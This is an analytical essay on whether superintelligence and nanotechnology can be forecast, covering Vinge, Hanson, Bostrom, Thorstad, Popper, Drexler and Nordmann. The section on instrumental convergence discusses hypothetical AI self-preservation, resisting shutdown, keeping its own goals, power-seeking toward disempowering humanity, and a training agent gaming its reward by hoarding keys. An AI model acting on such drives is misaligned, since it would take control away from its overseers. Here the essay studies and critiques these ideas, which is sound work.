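Good's argument ends with machines that design their own successors. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, asked what anyone could say about the world after that, and his answer was very little. He first met the difficulty as a young writer, when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell turned it down and told him that nobody could write such a story. (Vinge tells this in a passage that opens Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety.)

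Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a March 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity. According to a colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered a greater-than-human mind essential.

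### The hardware trend and the date

Vinge listed four ways in which such a mind might appear. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades, and he based his thirty-year forecast largely on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

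The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, but the wider range is still open. Vinge stood by that range in 2003, in notes included in a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (2013). In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also compared computers with the brain, and he argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

Anyone judging the forecast in 2030 will have to decide what counts as "greater than human intelligence". Vinge's phrase sets a lower standard than superintelligence as defined here, and it includes people working with machines. He remarked in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, so on a loose enough reading, the event had happened before he gave the talk.

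The hardware evidence was also weaker than his range suggests. He described a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992, where participants disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's computing power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believe, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a gap of 1,000 takes ten doublings, or about twenty years, to close, and a gap of ten billion takes 33 doublings, or about 66 years. Hardware parity could therefore have come in 2012 or could come in 2058, and Vinge expected the software to take longer than the hardware.

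### Signs that it is not coming

Unlike most forecasters of superintelligence, Vinge described what the world would look like if he was wrong. If neurons are much more powerful than people think, or if the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought this would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

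Something like the first part of the sign Vinge named did happen. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly around 2005, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. But manufacturers put more processors on each chip, engineers automated more of the design work, and the computing power available for AI kept growing. So the sign did not appear in the form that would have counted against him.

By 2003, he thought he had left out the strongest objection, which was that people might build the hardware and still fail to organise it into anything superhuman. He gave this a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law":

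maximum effectiveness of software ∝ log(effectiveness of hardware).

If hardware doubles every two years, its logarithm rises by the same amount every two years, so software would improve at a steady rate and never accelerate. This argument has the same form as Thorstad's complaint that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvements, and the same weakness, because the law means nothing until someone says how to measure effectiveness. Vinge acknowledged this problem when he first proposed the law in 1998, calling his own statement of it "a bungle".

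In 1998 he also made a more useful suggestion. If programmers kept treating large systems as deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods on very powerful hardware, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years, between 2008 and 2013, the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and AI developers have relied ever since on large networks trained on examples instead of programmed rule by rule. He predicted the method well, but that is only indirect evidence for the Singularity, since biological methods could also stop short of superhuman intelligence.

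His other signs were vaguer. He expected automation to take over higher and higher kinds of work until it caused true technological unemployment. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. When he began writing, he recalled, an idea took decades to spread, but by 1993 the delay seemed to be about eighteen months. He added that this might just be his imagination failing with age.

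### What has to be discarded

Vinge called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it to the gap between animals and people. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, a process of real-world trial and error in which many die. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to do this faster still would leave people about as far behind as people have left the animals.

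The analogy is about speed, but Vinge thought a faster mind would be a smaller change than a different kind of mind. He imagined a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely think of some helpful advice that led them to release him. Vinge called this faster thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong kind.

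Vinge later explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and general relativity, for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. The comparison with physics fits a more modest claim than the one his readers usually remember, because a model can fail completely in one place and still work very well nearby. General relativity breaks down at the centre of a black hole, but astronomers use it to predict the orbits of stars around the black hole in the middle of our galaxy.

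People conflate three claims associated with Vinge: that nobody can predict what a superhuman intelligence will do, that nobody can predict anything about the world once one exists, and that nobody can predict when one will arrive. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others.

Vinge did not hold the claim about timing in a strong form, since he offered a range of dates. He also thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. These views are compatible, just as seismologists can estimate the chance of a large earthquake near San Francisco in the next thirty years without being able to name the day. However, seismologists have a long record of earthquakes to work from, while Vinge had only one hardware trend and no earlier Singularities.

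Vinge did not consistently apply the claim to the world after superhuman intelligence either. After saying that our models must be discarded, he described superhuman minds that communicate at very high bandwidth, copy and merge parts of themselves, and use human-level machines for menial jobs such as signal processing. He thought human extinction was possible. He also confidently predicted that competition between governments would make the development of superhuman intelligence unstoppable, though that forecast concerns the period before it arrives.

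### The 1998 exchange

The best early test of these claims was a debate among people who took Vinge seriously. The economist Robin Hanson, who organised it, explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that discussions of the Singularity tended to wander too much for anyone to examine the idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Fifteen of the messages, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), give a fair idea of the discussion.

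The software developer Hal Finney argued that people might predict some simple aspects of a superintelligence's behaviour while missing nearly all of its thoughts. He was responding to a popular comparison with insects, which suggests that people would understand nothing about a superintelligence, just as insects understand nothing about human society. Finney replied that insects don't understand anything in the human sense, and that it was fairer to ask whether an insect's built-in model of the world works when there are people in it. It often does, since butterflies avoid large animals, including humans with nets, and lice, ants and cockroaches have long lived off human beings.

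This refutes the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing, but it offers less reassurance about what people could predict. Natural selection fitted insects to large animals over millions of years, through the deaths of countless insects, whereas people have had no practice with superintelligence. The insects' model also fails when humans do something new, so a cockroach that runs from a shoe will still eat poisoned bait.

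Bostrom went further and named things he thought people could predict with reasonable confidence. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes his comment. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. If many agents competed, economic reasoning would explain some of their behavior. Since people would create or become the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, and those values would determine what the world looked like. One could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time and work out what each would lead to.

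Bostrom also objected that if nothing about the aftermath could be known, there would be no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could tell which actions would help. This is a good argument against treating unpredictability as settled, but it doesn't show that the future is predictable. His own predictions rest on large assumptions. His forecast from the machine's values assumes that its builders succeed in giving it the values they intend, and he acknowledged that a serious mistake could make them fail. His forecast about space assumes that the machine would want more space, which he did not establish for every set of values. In the same exchange, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested the safer approach of starting with what the laws of physics exclude.

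Hanson disputed the idea that minds fall into levels, each incomprehensible to those below. He thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, and that a creature with human powers of abstraction could understand a much greater mind in general terms, if slowly. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He thought the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person and owe its superiority to extraordinarily good intuition, in which case people could imagine it fairly well. He was now content to defend the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

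Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted this but questioned the timing. Almost anyone would agree that our descendants may be unimaginable in a billion years. Vinge expected the same amount of change within a few years of the first superhuman machine, and Hanson could find no analysis to support this, only the analogy with evolution. He took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up as processors do, which he said does not fit economic history. Growth accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and in the twentieth century computers became vastly faster without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers might matter only above some threshold, once their total power overtook that of human brains. That is possible, and it would explain why faster computers had little effect on growth, but as long as nobody knows where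 the threshold is, this evidence cannot count against the theory.

In his next message, Vinge restated his two points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that it would make progress less understandable, and insisted that they did not specify what the world would be like afterwards. He said he liked speculating about that world, usually after acknowledging that "I shouldn't have any business doing so", and added a smiley. Hanson, who had hoped for a definite concept that people could criticise, gave up. He concluded that "singularity" meant only that big changes would come when there were superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed and dates were not part of the concept and Vinge would not elaborate on them or defend them.

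The complaint is mostly fair. Almost any surprising future would count as "less understandable", so the mild claim is very hard to refute. But Hanson overlooked the more testable claims Vinge had made elsewhere, in his dates and his list of signs. Vinge also didn't treat the Singularity as certain. In the message that annoyed Hanson, he ranked a very sudden takeoff first and no Singularity at all second, the latter because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Yudkowsky probably gave the best diagnosis in a reply that Hanson (1998) quoted, where he said that debate would need a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge.

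Although Vinge claimed that prediction stops at superhuman intelligence, he had a practical reason to speculate about it. If the transition took decades, he wrote, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Yudkowsky later described more precisely what a person can expect of a smarter opponent, an idea that became known as Vingean uncertainty. Arbital explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. Its programmers were far weaker players than Kasparov, so they could not have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to succeed. As a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less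 sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

Chess ratings make it possible to put a number on the second half of this. Under the usual formula, a player who is rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a program rated 1,200 points above a club player, *E* is about 0.999. The club player may have no idea what the program will do on move 20, and can still be almost certain of losing.

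An observer can be confident of a game's outcome without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary rival to Deep Blue called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and an observer, with no idea which is best, gives each a probability of 5 percent. Her forecast is well calibrated but not very informative. RandomBlue chooses its moves by lottery, using exactly her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

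She would also react differently to a surprise. If Deep Blue plays *z* where she expected *x*, then by its own calculation

EU(*z*) > EU(*x*),

where EU is the estimated chance of winning after each move. She should conclude that *z* is probably better than she realised and that her position is worse than she thought. When RandomBlue makes an odd move, the lottery has merely come up with a bad one. The difference arises because she cannot work through all the possible continuations. Someone with unlimited computing power could derive the result from the moves, but she has to rely on a separate belief, that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to wins.

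That belief needs support, and in chess there is a lot of it. The programmers set the program's goal, everyone agrees on what a win is, the program's rating comes from the many games it has played, and the rules limit what it can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice facing the best chess program, who cannot imagine everything it might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

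A superintelligence acting in the world might have none of these features. If its goal is unknown, predicting its success means predicting only that it will get whatever it wants, which rules out almost nothing. If the goal is known but loosely stated, such as "make people healthier", very different outcomes might count as success. It would also have no track record in the situations that matter most, because nobody could have seen it act with that much power before. The chess example refutes the strong claim that people can know nothing about a mind smarter than theirs, but in that example they already know nearly everything else.

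The example's other claim, that the moves are unpredictable, also has exceptions. Arbital notes that it fails in simple, closed games. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than an adult who knows the best moves, so even a superintelligence would be predictable there. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that somebody could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its calculations with pen and paper. This is right in principle, but the calculation would take far too long to be useful, and the article claims only that people cannot predict the moves without a machine's help. The objection does show that the limit is one of time and computing power rather than anything mysterious about superior minds.

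Yampolskiy offers what he calls a proof that no one can predict a superintelligence's decisions precisely and consistently. A person who could do so could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts its definition. The argument rules out prediction by unaided insight, but not by a person who has a copy of the program and enough computers to run it, because reading off an answer takes no great intelligence. It also doesn't rule out predicting single decisions, since a beginner can often see that a grandmaster is about to take an undefended queen. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and he gives the comparison of physical processes whose outcomes can be predicted without following every atom. He concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible, but this does not rule out AI that is less than perfectly safe.

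### Similar means for different goals

If we don't know a mind's goal, we need another basis for predicting what it will do. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. Superconducting cables in the machine would suggest that its builders needed to move electrical energy efficiently. The idea that different goals lead to similar means is called instrumental convergence, and it is the most serious attempt so far to predict the behaviour of unknown minds.

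Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, proposed in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, preferred to call them instrumental values, because a machine need not feel them the way a person feels hunger. He remarked that few people have a drive to file a tax return, but filing one helps them avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals. You can therefore predict that a stranger will file one without knowing the stranger's ambitions.

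Bostrom began from the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom saw three ways to predict its behaviour even though its goal could be almost anything. If its designers are competent, they know which goal they gave it. If somebody made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. If neither is true, one can still ask what would be useful for almost any goal.

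The first goal Bostrom expected most intelligent agents to share was survival. A machine that wants sand counted next year has a reason to exist next year, even if it places no value on its own life. The second was keeping its present goals, because a machine that stopped caring about sand would stop counting it. He allowed for several exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to make itself a trustworthy partner, or simplifies them because they take up too much storage. He also argued that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice what would help them. In this respect, a more intelligent agent should be easier to predict than a less intelligent one, which is almost the opposite of what people take from Vinge.

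Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates two claims. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first, because agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. The conclusion that worries people about AI also requires a third, much stronger claim, that these agents would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Bostrom worded the thesis more carefully than some who later used it. He wrote that agents would care about survival "to some degree", and a machine that cares to some degree might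 still accept being switched off.

Defenders reply that AI systems could end up with goals that do not include a normal person's scruples. Thorstad grants that training often goes slightly wrong. For example, one agent rewarded for opening chests with keys learned to collect keys, and where there were plenty of them it ignored the chests. But he thinks this is very different from a machine that would sacrifice all of humanity for power, and he doubts that the mistakes of very simple systems will grow as systems become more advanced. As evidence, he describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

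Thorstad is right to distinguish between knowing that power is useful and pursuing it, and the distinction means that catastrophe cannot be deduced from rationality alone. His example is less persuasive, because a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what it does when given a task and the tools to complete it. By his own reasoning about power, a model could know what is right without doing it.

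Some researchers have tried to replace intuition with theorems. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, aims to show that in a particular mathematical setting, "most" possible goals favour keeping options open, and being switched off removes nearly all options. Thorstad argues that such results do not establish the catastrophic version of the claim either. A more basic worry is that developers do not pick goals at random, so what is true of most possible goals may not hold for the few they choose.

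In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to examine the claim that power is a convergent goal. He finds some truth in it but warns that it may have limited predictive use, because one often cannot say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. A seat in parliament, for example, gives more power than a fortune for some purposes and less for others. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because complete control would serve practically any goal. No such machines exist, so the claim is least predictive for the machines that researchers can experiment on.

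Predicting from convergence also requires more knowledge of the world than it first appears to. The forecast about tax returns works because everybody knows the tax laws and the penalties. A superintelligence could be in circumstances it had largely created, where it might be hard to guess what is useful. Omohundro's thesis includes the qualification "unless explicitly counteracted", so if an AI system showed no interest in acquiring resources, a defender could always say that its training had counteracted the tendency. The thesis is testable only if its author says in advance which systems should show the tendency, how strongly, and what would suppress it.

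### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper had already argued, for reasons that have little to do with superior minds, that one part of the future is closed to prediction. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories that claim to know where history is going, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
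2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Popper wrote that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could state next year's discovery in full would already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. When his friends ask what a wheel is, he has to explain it, and in doing so he invents it. Popper also argued, more strictly, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

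Popper's point about calculating machines means that a superintelligence, like human beings, could not foresee its own discoveries before making them. It might foresee what human scientists will discover next year, since it would be studying them from outside. Human beings are worse placed, because they have to predict both their own discoveries and the machine's.

But Popper's argument gives no special status to superhuman intelligence. Physicists in 1900 could not have described a nuclear power station, even though human beings made the discoveries that led to it. Superhuman researchers might shorten the period over which people can make useful forecasts. Suppose that period is twenty years at the present rate of discovery. If machines made discoveries ten times as fast, the same amount of new knowledge would arrive in two years, and forecasts would go out of date ten times sooner. The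 most defensible form of Vinge's claim seems to be that prediction gets steadily harder as research speeds up, to a degree that depends on the size of the speed-up, but never stops altogether.

Popper acknowledged that his argument still allows some predictions. It allows conditional ones, such as an economist's forecast that a cap on rents will reduce the number of flats to let. It allows people to say what cannot happen, so far as they have the laws of nature right. It even allows some predictions of when a discovery will be made, as long as they leave out its content. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project expected to read the human genetic sequence within fifteen years, and they declared it complete in 2003, although nobody in 1990 could have written the sequence down. They had a method that worked, and they could estimate how fast it would improve. A date for superintelligence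 is the same kind of forecast if today's methods, with more chips and data, are enough to produce it. If superintelligence needs an idea that nobody has had yet, nobody can work out the date from a hardware curve like Vinge's.

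## The dispute over speculation about nanotechnology

Popper's argument doesn't rule out claims about what future tools could do, as long as those claims don't depend on discoveries not yet made. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, built his career on such claims about nanotechnology, the control of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). He proposed machines the size of large molecules that would build things by putting atoms exactly where a design requires, an idea made famous by his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He later described desktop factories in which trillions of these machines would make tablet computers, aircraft parts and rolls of solar film. Philosophers spent much of the 2000s arguing about whether anyone should discuss the consequences of such technology.

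### Designing what nobody can build yet

Drexler called his method exploratory engineering. The historian McCray explains in *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013) that this means designing things that obey the laws of physics and chemistry but that nobody can build yet. Unlike ordinary engineers, who design a product in order to make it, exploratory engineers design one to learn what a later generation could make. A design that would work sets a lower bound on what future engineers will be able to do, though they will probably find a better way to do it.

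Drexler's main precedent is spaceflight. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reproduces a passage in which he points out that engineers in the early twentieth century lacked the skills and metalworking techniques to build large rockets. But they understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure, so those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

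The calculation is short. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the main equation in 1903:

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where Δ*v* is the speed the rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its mass before and after burning its fuel. Reaching orbit takes a gain of about 9.3 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, *m*₀/*m*₁ must be about 22, so the tanks, engines and payload together can make up only 4.5 percent of the launch mass. If the tanks and engines alone come to 8 percent, the rocket cannot reach orbit.

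Two stages solve the problem. Each has to gain only 4.65 kilometres per second, so each can finish with 21 percent of its starting mass. Subtracting 8 percent for the stage's own structure leaves 13 percent for whatever it carries. The payload is 13 percent of 13 percent, or about 1.7 percent of the launch mass, which is 17 tonnes for a thousand-tonne rocket. An engineer in 1903 might reasonably have distrusted the 8 percent figure. Doubling it to 16 percent would reduce the payload to under 3 tonnes, but the rocket would still reach orbit.

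Doubling the weight is an example of the safety margin that exploratory engineering needs. A manufacturer can test a prototype and trim the excess, and must do so to compete. Someone who cannot build the thing has no prototype to test, so the design must still work if several of the estimates are badly wrong. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay named after Drexler's other term for exploratory engineering, limits the method to simple designs with conservative margins, based on mature and well-demonstrated science. This excludes designs for wormholes, because the physics is too new, and predictions of a dramatic breakthrough in weather forecasting, because they assume that scientists will find a theory they do not have.

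By this standard, most claims about superintelligence look more like the weather example than the rocket example. No established theory predicts a mind's abilities from its design, as Tsiolkovsky's equation predicts a rocket's speed. Scaling laws come closest, but only within the range researchers have measured. The method is better suited to narrower questions, such as how much computing a given supply of energy could support.

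### How far away, and how certain

Hanson, who had pressed Vinge for a definite concept in 1998, admires Drexler's technical work and thinks little in it is likely to be very wrong. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he objects that the method gives almost no indication of how fast change would come. Drexler's conclusions would be true whether technology reached the limits of nanotechnology after a few more centuries at its present rate of progress or after millennia at a tenth of that rate. Yet Drexler often wrote as if the change would be sudden, and he worried about countries gaining overwhelming military advantages. Hanson could find no argument for this except that a mature nanotechnology would do many things quickly. He replied that jet planes can circle the world in a day or two, but the first country to industrialise did not conquer the world that quickly.

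Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no sign of acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. A straight-line projection from his figures gives roughly 60 to 240 years. His criticism of the word "soon" seems slightly unfair, since Drexler also wrote that the path would not be short and that revolutionary results would not come quickly, but his criticism about suddenness is better. A reader of his post commented that the estimate assumes humans do the research, and that machine researchers could shorten it. That may be right, but it makes the date for nanotechnology depend on the date for AI, which is no easier to predict.

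The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review for the US National Academies, was the fullest official assessment. Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, was feasible for manufacturing. The committee found it feasible for materials and simple devices. It then considered the broader question of whether factories could build complex products with molecular precision, which was close to what Drexler proposed.

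One difficulty is that simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of parts. If each part goes wrong once in a million times, a product with a million parts is perfect about 37 percent of the time, and a product with a billion parts almost never is. A practical factory would therefore need some way to sort and correct its components, as living cells do. Drexler had given technical arguments that his machines could work quickly with very few errors and little wasted energy. The committee accepted that these arguments used established science, but experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that could link the theory to real systems.

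Drexler has since described the Academies' assessment as favourable, but it was more mixed than that. Although the committee found no error that ruled out his machines, it pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. It compared his work to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper and to studies of space elevators, which would hang from orbit on cables that nobody can manufacture. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. Both ideas began as sound calculations about devices beyond the tools of the day, so sound calculations alone cannot show which such devices will eventually be built.

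Even critics of Drexler's designs accepted that some radical nanotechnology is possible. Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* argues that living cells prove this, since they already make molecules with great precision, process information and convert energy. But cells work on very different principles from Drexler's scaled-down mechanical engineering, so they are weak evidence for his particular machines. The human brain supports claims about AI in the same limited way. Nine years after the Academies' report, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics gave Drexler's goal little explicit attention, although fields that might contribute to it, such as building structures out of DNA, were active.

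### Nordmann on "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought people should settle such technical questions before discussing the ethics of the results. In an unpublished article whose recommendations appear in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, he called for an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility, and for scientists with the courage to publicly distinguish what is physically possible from what is technically feasible. His main target was the debate about human enhancement, technologies that would remove people's physical and mental limits. He criticised both sides, because people who condemn immortality as an offence against human nature treat it as a real prospect, as do those who demand it.

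Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes an error he calls "foreshortening the conditional", in which someone supposes that a technology might be possible and then demands action now, as if it were on its way. In his clearest example, he accepts that *if* people could ever conquer ageing, they would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within some relevant period is already "complicit with murder". This version drops the "if" and no longer requires anyone to show that the research might succeed.

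Nordmann does not attribute the foreshortened version to anyone. The nearest thing he quotes is a remark by Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing, that he sees no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. De Grey's remark is much milder. But the error is real, and probability makes it easy to see. Suppose that a consequence *C* can only come about through a technology *A*. Then

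p(*C*) = p(*C* | *A*) × p(*A*).

If *A* has a 1 percent chance of happening, and *C* has a 90 percent chance of following from *A*, then the chance that both happen is 0.9 percent. The foreshortened argument leaves out the 1 percent, which makes *C* seem 90 percent likely.

Nordmann also shows how a growth curve can hide the missing step. In 2002, paralysed patients using brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and about four years later they could send 40, or around five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at a similar rate of progress, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. But two measurements are not enough to determine what "a similar rate" is. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 7,200 bits on the same scale. Patients would have reached that speed around 2013 if the increase from 2 to 40 was exponential,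 but would not reach it until around 2760 if it was a steady gain of 9.5 bits a minute each year.

In 2023, two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the normal speed. The workshop's forecast was too early but far from absurd, and Nordmann was too dismissive of it. But he was right that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts. The 2023 implants picked up signals for attempted speech movements, which are much easier to find in the brain than thoughts are.

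Nordmann's list also includes some futurologists' argument that if machines become more and more capable of acting for themselves, criminal law must change to hold them responsible. By 2026, AI agents were writing programs and running experiments on their own, so much of the condition had come true within two decades. The conclusion still does not follow automatically, since courts can hold the companies and users responsible. Nordmann's criticism applies even when a prediction comes true, because it concerns the missing step in the argument.

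### Scarce concern and unimaginable people

Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that people should not waste it on "incredible futures" while current developments need attention. While ethicists discussed machines that might read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or depression and can alter a patient's mood. He thought this treatment deserved much more discussion than it got.

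He contrasts enhancement with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible and then looked for ways to slow it, without calling for an ethics of life under water. This is a good model for handling a threat once there is evidence for it, but it makes the early stages look easier than they were. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, decades before anyone had measured a warming trend. To get that evidence, somebody had to take a calculation about a distant possibility seriously enough to start measuring.

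Nordmann's sharpest criticism concerns the burden of proof. In 2006, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann accuses him of treating a lack of certainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and compares this to creationists' demand for equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. His objection to the logic has some merit, but Bostrom does not quite say that the outcomes are equally likely, and considering a possibility requires much less than a 50 percent chance. Bostrom's case is also stronger now, twenty years into the fifty, because human-level AI is a much more plausible prospect than it was when Nordmann called it "incredible".

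Nordmann's last complaint is that some questions about transformed people are unintelligible. He argues that it is strictly impossible to imagine ourselves as something other than we are. We can picture a person who sees further or sleeps less, because we are then treating the person as a machine with one setting turned up. But he thinks we have no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity as a whole would be better. He asks whether the world would improve if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and wonders whether a crowd of them would start fighting.

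This complaint seems overstated. Literacy changed people's minds profoundly, and an illiterate parent can still judge that a child would be better off learning to read. The complaint also has limited force against discussions of what a superintelligent machine could do, rather than what it would be like to be one. It has more force against confident claims about what people merged with machines would want.

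Nordmann thought that philosophers could use wild scenarios to explore human nature, as Descartes used his deceiving demon, provided that nobody mistook them for foresight. He suggested that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it underpins research somebody is currently funding. By this test, speculation about new materials was more reasonable in 2007 than speculation about mind-reading. By 2026 several of the world's richest companies were spending heavily with the stated aim of building AGI, so by the same test their vision deserves scrutiny now. Nordmann would presumably start with what the companies are asking for now and whether their promises are credible.

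### Roache's reply and the search for a middle position

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that if ethicists avoided every case that seemed too speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their work was heading. She argued that the rule would also exclude some of the most important projects in ethics. In her view, the amount of speculation is a distraction, and ethicists should concentrate on whatever does most to bring about what is valuable, rather than on current issues as such or the most likely ones. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports her on one point, since preparing for a very unlikely outcome can be worthwhile if the outcome is severe enough.

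Roache dealt mainly with the claim that ethical concern is scarce. She set aside Nordmann's complaint that foreshortened arguments make scenarios look more probable than they are, and his complaint about unintelligibility. She thought neither was a compelling case against speculation by itself, and that the problem of unintelligibility arguably did not exist. Leaving out the complaint about probability weakens her reply, because a cost-benefit analysis requires an estimate of probability, and if Nordmann is right, the people who discuss a scenario most are likely to estimate it too high.

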